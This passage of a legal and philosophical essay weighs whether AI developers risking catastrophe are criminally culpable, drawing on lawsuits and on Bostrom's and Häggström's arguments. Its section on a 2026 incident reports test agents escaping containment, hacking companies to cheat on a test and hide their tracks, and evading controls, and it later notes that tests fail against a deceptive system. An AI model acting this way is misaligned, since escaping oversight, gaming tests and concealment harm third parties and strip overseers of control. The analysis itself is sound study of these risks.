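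- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- trying to build AI as intelligent as people, or more so;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- putting into use systems that break into other people's computers;
- putting into use systems that their developers could lose control of.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. Because the order would cover development, it would apply to work that might never reach a customer. The limit is fairly clear, but it treats a slightly better coding assistant the same as a system that could take over its own development.

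Counting years of work as one act has a different problem. It resembles blaming Simons's motorist for the accident he could expect over 700,000 miles of driving. It is better to ask what the person has committed himself to. A roulette player who decides at the start to keep pulling until the gun fires has accepted far more than the risk of the first pull. That isn't true of a player who would stop at the first sign of danger, provided there would be such a sign. Likewise, a company that plans to build ever more capable systems whatever its tests show has taken on the total risk, while one with a real stopping point has a good argument that each decision should be judged separately.

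### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents internally with reduced safeguards when they escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company, apparently to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the nonprofits, OpenAI did not find out until days later.

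Testing a model without its usual restraints is a reasonable way to learn how dangerous it is, so the test was a sort of precaution. But without those restraints, safety depended on containing the model, and the containment failed. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three intrusions it had not noticed, from test environments it had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure. The errors resemble those of the American laboratories that sent out dangerous samples they believed were harmless.

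On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

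In criminal law, ignoring a sign of danger may be reckless, but missing one is at most negligent. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports a stronger accusation in the same suit, that OpenAI *knowingly* built and tested experimental technology without the necessary protection and monitoring. If Bonta can prove that, his evidence would also help a prosecutor. No court has yet tested these accusations.

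OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He also said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. That may help OpenAI show that it did not depart grossly from how others in the industry behave, although a whole industry can be reckless. But his statement also makes it harder for any of the laboratories to claim they did not know about the danger.

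The break-in matters most for decisions made after it. Before July, an executive could have regarded an escape as theoretical. In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could get round technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Any AI executive who now tests a more capable system with the same protections has had a warning at least as clear as the one Richard Pears got from his passenger.

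The July attack is strong evidence of a risk of further break-ins but weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, because the step from hacking to mass death is still large. An agent that breaks into a website to cheat on a test shows that a company can lose control of its systems, but not that the loss would kill anyone. By contrast, a passenger who tells a drunk driver to slow down is warning him about the crash that later happens.

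### Pauses, a shelved model and a dropped pledge

The companies can also point to costly precautions. After Florida asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, the company said it had paused training its most capable ones and would not resume until it had added safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

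Shelving a finished product because of a bad test result is close to what Compton said he would have done at Trinity. It would be hard to persuade a jury that people who did this did not care whether anyone died. The decision to pause is slightly weaker evidence of concern for others. It came after the damage in July, while regulators and state officials were pressing the company, so it may have shown only prudence.

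In February 2026, Anthropic moved the other way in its written policy by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had set the kind of stopping point that allows a company's decisions to be judged one at a time. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on how close its rivals are, a factor unrelated to how dangerous its model is.

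Anthropic could answer that pausing alone would protect nobody if a less careful company took the lead. This may be true, but it bears on whether the risk is justified and does not make the model any safer. Removing the promise does not prove indifference either. A company may drop a promise because it no longer intends to keep it, or because it has realised that it could not honestly make it. The company's conduct when a model fails an important test is better evidence of its attitude than either version of the policy.

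CBS News reports that chief executives Altman, Amodei and Musk all later supported an industry-wide slowdown in October. A joint slowdown has legal risks, because a separate lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow development. A company can hardly be blamed for failing to coordinate with its rivals if the law forbids it, but the suit, whatever its merits, does not affect a company's freedom to stop on its own.

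On this evidence, a charge of extreme indifference against either OpenAI or Anthropic would be weak. Both companies test for the danger, report at least some of their failures and have sometimes acted on the results. A charge of ordinary recklessness is more plausible, because the incidents suggest that precautions have not kept up with the dangers the companies themselves describe. The case would be much stronger against a company that saw a serious test failure and released the model anyway.

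### Obstacles to a murder charge

Extreme-indifference murder requires a death, and the feared catastrophe has not happened. If AI did kill everyone, no court would be left to try the case, so the charge could apply only to a smaller disaster that courts survived. Before any disaster, prosecutors can charge only endangerment offences, which carry far lower penalties.

Companies are also hard to convict when people have died. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company operating it criminally liable. They charged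 the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device.

Ford's engineers knew how a Pinto might catch fire, but nobody can describe in similar detail how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. A user's crime or another company's changes to the model might also come between the developer's decision and the deaths. The guide suggests that AI's unpredictability may protect developers from charges that require proof they acted knowingly.

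Unpredictability is a weak defence against a charge of recklessness, because a person who releases something powerful, knowing he cannot predict what it will do, is aware of a risk. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their California apartment building. She had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She could not have known whom they would attack or when. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice, the state's equivalent of depraved-heart murder, requires awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

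The dogs are a useful comparison because in both cases the owner benefits from something that acts by itself, has seen it misbehave and cannot fully control it. But Knoller kept walking her dogs through the building unmuzzled, whereas OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. Her dogs had also physically threatened people before they killed anyone, while the agents had attacked computer systems.

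Athrappully reports that a California law on which the nonprofits rely prevents a developer in a civil case from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff would still have to connect the harm with what the developer did.

Another problem is finding a guilty person. Slabe, a research fellow who works on AI liability, explains that American law makes a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while under English law its liability depends on senior managers. Both rules require a person with a guilty mind, and an AI system does not have one. In a large laboratory, the engineer who set up a faulty test environment may not have known how dangerous the model was, and the researcher who knew may have had no say in running it.

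This is less of an obstacle at the top of the company. A chief executive who publicly estimates the risk and also approves the next model is both aware of the risk and responsible for the decision to take it, much as Espenhahn was at the Turin steelworks. It would still be hard to say how much of an industry-wide risk was his, especially if his rivals were building similar systems. In *Atencio* the judges did not ask how much each player had added to the danger, but those players had joined in a single game. AI companies are competing, and although each company's progress spurs on the others, that alone may not make them partners in a crime.

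### Florida's investigation and the proposed new offences

Some campaigners argue that, under existing law, prosecutors might be able to charge a company with reckless endangerment for building an AI system that could kill large numbers of people. They say such a company is doing shoddy work on something safety-critical, like a contractor who uses poor materials in a bridge. They concede that such a case would be highly unusual in the United States, where courts prefer to punish behaviour resembling something that has already killed people.

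Reckless endangerment requires only a risk, so prosecutors could charge it without a victim. But they would still have to prove that the risk was real and that a particular act created it. An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but in an AI case the prosecution would have to rely on disputed personal estimates, and defence experts could sincerely testify that the chance was close to zero. A charge based on the hacking of a hospital or a power grid would be easier to prove than one based on extinction. Pennsylvania's offence of risking a catastrophe might suit such a case better because it refers broadly to any means of causing widespread damage, though nobody seems to have tried it.

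The nonprofits are avoiding the criminal standard by suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response. Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said it was "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. That claim is too broad, because the makers of cars, ladders and medicines all know their products are unsafe in some respect. The court will have to decide whether this risk is too great, the same judgement jurors make about recklessness.

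The only criminal investigation among these cases concerns a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner is charged with killing two people in the attack, which also injured six. Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect* reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot advised Ikner on weapons and ammunition and on when and where he would find the most people. OpenAI says it gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere, did not encourage violence and reported the account to the police after learning of the attack.

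Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT had been a person, prosecutors "would be charging them with murder". But an accomplice usually has to intend the crime to succeed, and Just Security concludes that knowing about misuse and doing nothing is generally not enough. Managers of Backpage, a website that advertised prostitution, were convicted of facilitating it after staff edited advertisements to get them past the site's own rules. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms it offered other customers. OpenAI looks more like FedEx, because it offers ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people for ordinary purposes.

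Uthmeier also said he would look at who at OpenAI "should have done more". That describes negligence, or perhaps recklessness, and neither would normally make someone an accomplice to murder. Unlike the argument about extinction, his case involves a real shooting and victims, but it requires a mental state harder to prove than extreme indifference. It would also establish little about whether building frontier AI is reckless, since a chatbot's answers to one user pose a very different danger from losing control of a powerful system.

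Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (The News Service of Florida, 2026) reports that the suit followed a probe that had expanded to possible criminal charges. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. News reports up to then mention no criminal charges against OpenAI.

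Uthmeier has meanwhile asked for a new law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026) in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes these penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors. The proposal suggests that he has some doubt about how much the present law covers, though a prosecutor may also want a new offence because it would be easier to prove.

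Slabe has worked out an alternative in more detail, modelled on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the July break-in would count. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

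The offence avoids most obstacles to a murder charge. It doesn't require proof of a guilty mind in a machine or a particular employee, and the company has to produce the evidence about its safeguards, which it is best placed to do. Slabe prefers this offence to treating the AI as an employee, because the company would then be guilty however careful it had been. He also rejects strict criminal liability, under which precautions would be no defence, because it would condemn careful companies and discourage useful work.

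He describes the offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. A conviction would mean that the company had not been careful enough, which is a much milder judgement than extreme indifference. If no known method can reliably control a very capable system, as the nonprofits claim, a company might adopt every safeguard its rivals use and still fail to prevent a disaster. Jurors considering the defence would then have to decide whether the only reasonable precaution was not to build the system. And because the offence requires harm, it could punish a company for a smaller incident but not for risking a worse one.

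### Whether candour makes a company more culpable

The plaintiffs have more to quote from Amodei than from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, because Amodei gave a number. They quote Zuckerberg's milder remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether humanity will keep control of it. A court can infer almost nothing from this difference about which company's models are more dangerous.

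Grading people by their awareness has an awkward result, because a company that studies the risk and publishes an estimate gives prosecutors their best evidence, while one that never investigates can say it did not know. Any company that calculated Tegmark's Compton constant would give its opponents a figure to use in court. Platkin said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", but they could also make the two consistent by toning down their rhetoric.

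The usual reply is that the law can punish wilful blindness. Prosecutors can sometimes prove a guilty state of mind by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. An executive who suspects that a model is dangerous and cancels the tests to avoid seeing the results does not improve his legal position.

That works well against someone who has destroyed a report or stopped an investigation, but less well against a company that sincerely thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense and so never looks into it. Such a company has not deliberately avoided anything and would be negligent at most. Other companies' warnings make this position harder to defend, particularly since July, but an executive may hear a warning and honestly disbelieve it.

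A statement is also only evidence of a belief. Amodei would have been just as aware of the danger if he had kept his estimate to himself, and prosecutors could have looked for it in his emails or asked his colleagues. Silence therefore makes guilt harder to prove but doesn't reduce it. That is a good answer to the claim that the standard is unfair, but companies still have an incentive to stay silent, because they take legal advice to avoid being caught as well as to avoid doing wrong.

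Publishing an estimate can also help a defendant. People who are indifferent to a danger seldom warn the public about it, invite criticism and ask for regulation, so a defendant's warnings would count against the state of mind that *Feingold* requires. Fouchier's published calculation helped him in this way, even though its numbers were poor. But candour has limits, because a man who announces that there is a bullet in the gun and then pulls the trigger has mainly proved that he knew it was there.

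The law on share offerings also limits how quiet a company can be, since Anthropic could not have sold shares to the public without describing the risks. It described what *could* happen, without giving odds that a prosecutor could use. If companies are prosecuted for what they admit, they will therefore most likely keep mentioning catastrophe but stop saying how probable they think it is. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every frontier developer to estimate the risk and show its reasoning to an independent body. Slabe's offence would also encourage companies to estimate the risk, because a company that had never tried to do so would find it hard to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

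## Roulette or surgery: the dispute over the comparison

Critics who say that AI companies are playing Russian roulette usually mean it as a moral comparison, not a legal accusation of murder. They do not all have the same feature of the game in mind.

Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used the comparison mainly to describe the odds. In a 2023 article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, they argued that nobody could control a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any person. Control would require people to explain the system's choices, predict them, and check both the explanations and the predictions, which Hunt and Yampolskiy thought people could not do for a mind so far beyond their own. In their view, developers who made such systems somewhat safer would still be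 playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber".

This argument supports alarm better than it supports those odds. A system nobody can predict may do something terrible, but unpredictability alone does not make disaster nearly certain. Hunt and Yampolskiy add that much stronger groups or species generally crush or subjugate the weaker ones they meet. But those groups and species evolved to compete with one another, and an AI system may not resemble them. Hunt and Yampolskiy's practical demands are easier to defend. They want companies to prove their products are safe before releasing them, and they called for a pause in the meantime.

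Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with every person on Earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). His objection would hold even if Hunt and Yampolskiy's odds were far too high, because he objects to private companies taking such a risk with everyone's lives.

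### The patient with heart disease

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, rejects the Russian roulette comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He accepts that launching a superintelligence would be very risky, but he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates until he dies. With surgery, he may die on the operating table, but if he survives he can expect many more years in better health.

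Someone who quits Russian roulette gives up only a thrill, but a patient who cancels surgery still has the disease. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. He thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure their illnesses and reverse ageing, so refusing to build one would also lead to deaths.

If he is right, the consequences for culpability are large. The surgeon in the Colorado court's example was not reckless, because her patient would certainly have died without the operation. If launching superintelligence is like her operation, it is not reckless to any degree.

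### When a launch lengthens the average life

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

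Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the condition would be

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%.

By the same calculation, a fairly small gain would justify a launch at the odds of Russian roulette. At a risk of one in six, people would break even if success gave them an average of 48 years instead of 40, because 5/6 × 48 = 40. Any average gain of more than eight years would therefore justify the risk.

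Bostrom also gives more weight to each year after success if life becomes better as well as longer. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still raises the average, both if life stays as good as it is now and if it becomes twice as good.

| Years left after success | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17% | 58% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The arithmetic is sound, but whether anyone should act on it depends on the assumptions, especially the 1,400-year life expectancy. Bostrom calls that figure conservative because it ignores further gains, such as preventing accidents. But the simple model has only two outcomes, universal death and a long life for everyone. It excludes a superintelligence that spares people but serves a few powerful owners, or one whose medical benefits take many decades to reach the poor.

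### Why he favours a late pause

A patient may also put off surgery in the hope of a safer operation. Bostrom therefore compares launching now with launching after a delay of *t* years, during which safety research reduces the risk. The expected years of life are

years lived while waiting + chance of surviving the wait × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. An immediate launch gives an average of 700 years of life. The best delay in the model is just under nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32 per cent and the average has risen to about 774 years. A fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait. Beyond that point, ordinary deaths during further delay would lower the average by more than the added safety would raise it.

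If the risk is one in six, as in Russian roulette, launching at once is the better choice under the same formula unless research reduces the risk by more than about 11 per cent a year. With slower progress, expected deaths during the wait exceed the expected number of lives saved by the added safety in the model.

However, Bostrom expects safety research to advance unevenly, going fastest just after developers have a complete system, because researchers could then study that system and use it to help them. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He is warier of pauses imposed earlier or by governments, which might push the work into secret or military programmes or turn into permanent bans. He says his analysis does not by itself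 support any particular policy.

Bostrom's conclusion is less reckless than the 97 per cent figure suggests. A developer who followed it would stop at the most dangerous moment, run tests and use the results to decide what to do next. A roulette player cannot do this, because once he has spun the cylinder he can learn nothing more about it without ending the game.

### Leaving out everyone not yet born

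Bostrom counts only people alive now and says he is leaving future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

The answer depends heavily on whether future people are counted. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's own earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them lived for 73 years, extinction would prevent about 7 × 10¹⁷ years of life. A successful launch would give the eight billion people alive today only about 10¹³ extra years. If every year counts equally, including future people lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 15 in a million.

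That figure is no more reliable than the first, because it assumes that humanity is otherwise certain to have a long future. If superintelligence reduced the risk of extinction from other causes by ten percentage points, the same reasoning would allow a risk of about 10 per cent from the launch itself. Many philosophers also deny that people who may never exist have the same moral claim as people who already do. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, has himself come to see future generations as an impractical detour in this debate. He thinks the possible deaths of everyone now alive are reason enough for concern.

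Häggström is nevertheless angry about the omission. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's statement about later work "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and disown it when challenged. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom told other critics that he does not claim the view confined to existing people is the right one. He thinks it may be part of a better view, so its implications are worth working out. Philosophers often work this way, and Häggström is too quick to treat it as a tactic. But the paper's abstract begins by stating flatly that developing superintelligence is not like playing Russian roulette, and many readers will remember that claim without the condition attached to it.

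### Killing 97 per cent to save 3 per cent

Another objection concerns people who are already alive. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. The model therefore cannot tell two very different launches apart. One has a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody. The other is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the remaining 3 per cent another 1,400 years each. The average is the same in both cases:

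3% × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is slightly more than the 40 years people have now. So the model approves of both.

A critic in the online discussion argued that nearly everyone would be horrified by the second launch, which would kill 97 per cent of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The critic considered the first launch, the gamble, even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the second would leave about 240 million survivors who could still have descendants. On this argument, anyone who would refuse the second launch should also refuse the first.

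Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the figures appear in the paper's tables under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". The objection also applies to the later models. In the example with a nine-year delay, developers launch at a risk of 32 per cent, which under the formula is equivalent to certainly killing about 2.5 billion people.

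He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good on average. Many people would agree. But the distinction is a better defense for a government that permits AI development than for a company that launches the system, since the company does more than allow something to happen. Like a roulette player, the company can put lives at risk without setting out to kill anybody.

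Bostrom's remaining point was that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. They might prefer a gamble in which everybody lives or dies together to a lottery that leaves some people dead and others very long-lived. The two launches do differ in this way, but that is a strange reason to prefer the one that will probably leave nobody alive, and it does not show that either launch is permissible.

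### A sleeping stranger

A gamble can be very good for someone who never agreed to it. Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep and somehow knows that the stranger has one year to live. The man has a device that will kill the sleeper with a chance of one in six, and will otherwise give him 40 years. Using it would raise the stranger's expected life from one year to

5/6 × 40 ≈ 33 years.

The man switches it on without waking him.

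The stranger might well have said yes. He might also reasonably have preferred to be sure of his last year, perhaps to see a grandchild born. If he wakes up with 40 years ahead of him, he has gained a great deal, but he can still complain that someone gambled with his life without asking.

If the stranger dies, the man with the device is not much like James Malone, who held a gun to his friend for a game. The man took the risk for the stranger's benefit, so a jury could hardly say that he showed extreme indifference to the stranger's life. But he is not like the surgeon either, because she may operate only if her patient agrees, however good the odds, and the benefit to the stranger does not give the man the right to decide for him.

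His reason for not waking the stranger also matters. If it never occurred to him to ask, he was high-handed. If he kept quiet because he expected a refusal, he knew the stranger might not want the bargain and imposed it anyway. He may still have cared whether the stranger lived, but he disregarded the stranger's judgement of what that life was for.

Someone in the online discussion similarly objected that Bostrom's analogy left out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, that an analysis of the risks could help him make it, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. This is reasonable, but it means that although the analogy might persuade people to accept the operation, it cannot show that an AI company may operate on people who have not accepted it.

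### Asking eight billion people

Häggström uses a taxi ride to illustrate the importance of consent. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström remarks that the driver at least had the courtesy to ask, whereas Sam Altman had asked few people, if any, about the imminent release of OpenAI's GPT-5.

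The example supports asking for consent, but it gives people little reason to agree, because the gain is only five minutes. Häggström concedes that a new AI model might do far more good. A taxi taking a dying passenger to hospital would be closer to the case of Bostrom's patient, though the driver would still have to consider anyone else in the car.

Asking the whole world for consent is much harder than asking three passengers. If every person on Earth had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, yet anything less leaves some people exposed to a risk they refused. Häggström therefore concluded in 2025 that informed consent, as doctors understand it, does not suit decisions of this size. He asked instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks more specifically for consent from "a solid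 majority of the world's population". He considers Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist.

No existing institution could hold such a vote, and hardly any technology has ever had to pass one. A ban would also override the wishes of some people, including dying people who would gladly take the gamble. These are serious difficulties for Häggström's standard, but they do not make a ban equivalent to a launch. A government that bans a treatment leaves sick people with their disease, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the operation on healthy people as well.

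The people affected also have very different reasons to accept the risk. If success would give everyone an extra 20 years, then by the reasoning of Bostrom's simple model, someone with five years left gains on average from any launch with a risk below 1 − 5/25, or 80 per cent. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is 1 − 70/90, or about 22 per cent. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He adds that the best launch date comes sooner if society gives extra weight to those who are worse off. But everyone faces the same launch at the same time, and one with a 50 per cent risk would raise the older person's expected remaining life from five years to 12.5 while cutting the child's from 70 to 45.

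### What people would actually accept

Bostrom's calculations measure how long and how well people would live, but people may want other things. Häggström thinks that if asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, the average person would not say 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He expects that most people would think the question was mad.

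This is a guess, and Häggström cites no survey on the question. The polls in his 2025 paper suggest that a majority in Western countries would like to slow the race to superintelligence, but a person can want a slower race and still accept some risk. The guess is still plausible. Bostrom allows for caution by valuing each extra year a little less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. On that assumption alone, a person would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining time. Bostrom says that few people would take such a bet on a coin flip, and a 40 per cent chance of death is not much better.

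He also considers whether people would accept a different risk for the sake of their families. The old may want a delay for their grandchildren, and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. The calculation leaves out the preference of someone who wants humanity to continue after his own death, even though he is one of the existing people whose interests it is supposed to represent.

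A defender of the calculation could say that people are confused and would, on reflection, want to follow it. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose paternalism in every case, but he rejects it when it means taking a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone for the chance to give them very long lives.

People who have thought hard about the acceptable risk still disagree about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases at 2 per cent each would make extinction more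 likely than not. Although anyone is free to choose a Faust parameter, a developer who acts alone applies his own to everyone else.

### Would an emergency excuse the lack of consent?

A surgeon may generally operate without consent on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death, as long as she knows of no earlier refusal. The patient may die before he can answer, and nearly anyone in his place would want her to go ahead. A defender of AI companies might say that humanity is in the same position, since people are dying every day and nobody can get consent from all eight billion in time.

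The man with the device could not use this defence, because the stranger was only asleep and had a year to think it over. Most people are in a position similar to the stranger's. They can vote, answer surveys and argue with their governments, and for most of them the few years this might take are a small part of the life they have left. In Bostrom's own models, the best choice is often to wait months or years anyway, and people could use that time to discuss the decision.

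A woman with a month to live faces a real emergency and cannot wait for an election, and Bostrom is right to count her death as a harm of delay. But a surgeon who treats her without consent puts only her at risk. A launch would put everyone else in the same danger, including healthy people who have said they do not want it. The surgeon must also stop if she learns that the woman refused the operation while awake.

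The defence would be stronger if some other disaster were about to kill everybody and only a superintelligence could prevent it. If an asteroid were due to hit next week, there would be no time to ask for everyone's consent, and almost anyone would accept even a large risk, so the lack of consent would hardly count against the people who launched the superintelligence. Old age and ordinary disease kill a great many people, but they don't create an emergency of this kind.

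### Odds that nobody can count

A roulette player can work out his risk by counting the chambers in his revolver, but nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence that way, so a developer's figure is only a degree of belief. In what appears to be his own comment on his blog, Häggström declined to calculate the risk. He thought the uncertainties were so large that a calculation would only make the argument look more precise than it was.

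Not knowing the odds is no excuse by itself. Suppose a man picks up a six-chamber revolver and thinks it equally likely that the gun is empty or that it holds two cartridges. If he spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger, his credence that it will fire is

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/6 = 1/6.

As far as he knows, he is taking the same risk as a player who knows he has one cartridge. If he could have opened the cylinder and looked, he is arguably worse. His ignorance makes the comparison with ordinary roulette less exact but does not lower his culpability.

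A roulette player would be less culpable if he had been led honestly to believe that the gun was almost certainly empty. As in the flu dispute, a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny has a defence that the ordinary roulette player lacks, but a developer who believes the risk is 10 or 20 per cent is no less culpable because other experts give lower figures.

When the odds are uncertain, each outcome also gives evidence about them. If the man's gun does not fire, he should become more confident that it is empty, and his estimate of the chance that it would fire after a second spin and pull should fall from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent. Similarly, each AI model that does no great harm gives developers some reason to worry less. But a more capable model may differ from earlier ones in ways that change the risk, so their good record is weaker evidence than it looks.

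Uncertainty about the odds can justify stopping a company while making it harder to convict anyone who works there. Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to bear the burden of proving safety, which no company could do if nobody knows the odds. In a criminal court, the prosecution bears the burden and would have to prove what the developer believed.

### Odds that work or waiting can improve

In Russian roulette, the player cannot make the next pull safer by practising or waiting. AI developers may be able to reduce the danger through research, and if they do, they are less culpable, as people who take precautions ordinarily are. But a chance to reduce the risk also counts against anyone who does not take it. If a revolver holds two cartridges and one will fall out if the player waits a minute, a player who fires at once for no good reason has chosen a risk of one in three over one in six, and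 is more culpable than a player who never had the choice.

A developer might have a good reason not to wait. If people are dying of diseases the system could cure, more will die during a delay, and Bostrom's formula shows that this loss can exceed the gain in safety. A developer who has weighed this honestly is not like the impatient player. He would find it harder to explain skipping the short pause before full deployment, since even Bostrom, who favours speed, thinks safety work would achieve most at that stage.

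How much a pause helps depends on whether tests can show when to end it. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Häggström, who is more pessimistic, points out that developers can trust a test only if the system is not deceiving them, which is one of the things the test is supposed to establish. If he is right, a pause spent repeating the same tests would do little to improve safety, and developers who knew this could not claim much credit for pausing.

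### Developers in the same danger

Malone pointed the gun only at his friend, whereas the people who launch a superintelligence would die, along with their families, if it killed all of humanity. This makes them look less like Malone and more like the captain of a leaking ferry who sails with his passengers. The captain's presence on board is good evidence that he expected to reach the other side, but it does not show that the passengers knew about the leak or that he would have turned back for their sake alone.

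The developers' own exposure to the risk can lower their culpability by supporting their claim that they thought the risk was small or the benefit very large. As with the drivers in the Berlin race, it is weaker evidence that they cared about others, and weaker still if they stand to gain more than everyone else. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might win "disproportionate profits and glory", and that some may want to hurry for those reasons.

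His model shows how much this could matter. If success would give everyone 60 years instead of 40, an ordinary person gains on average from a launch with a risk of up to 33 per cent. Suppose a developer values the fame and money as much as another 60 years of life. His limit is then

1 − 40/(60 + 60) ≈ 67%.

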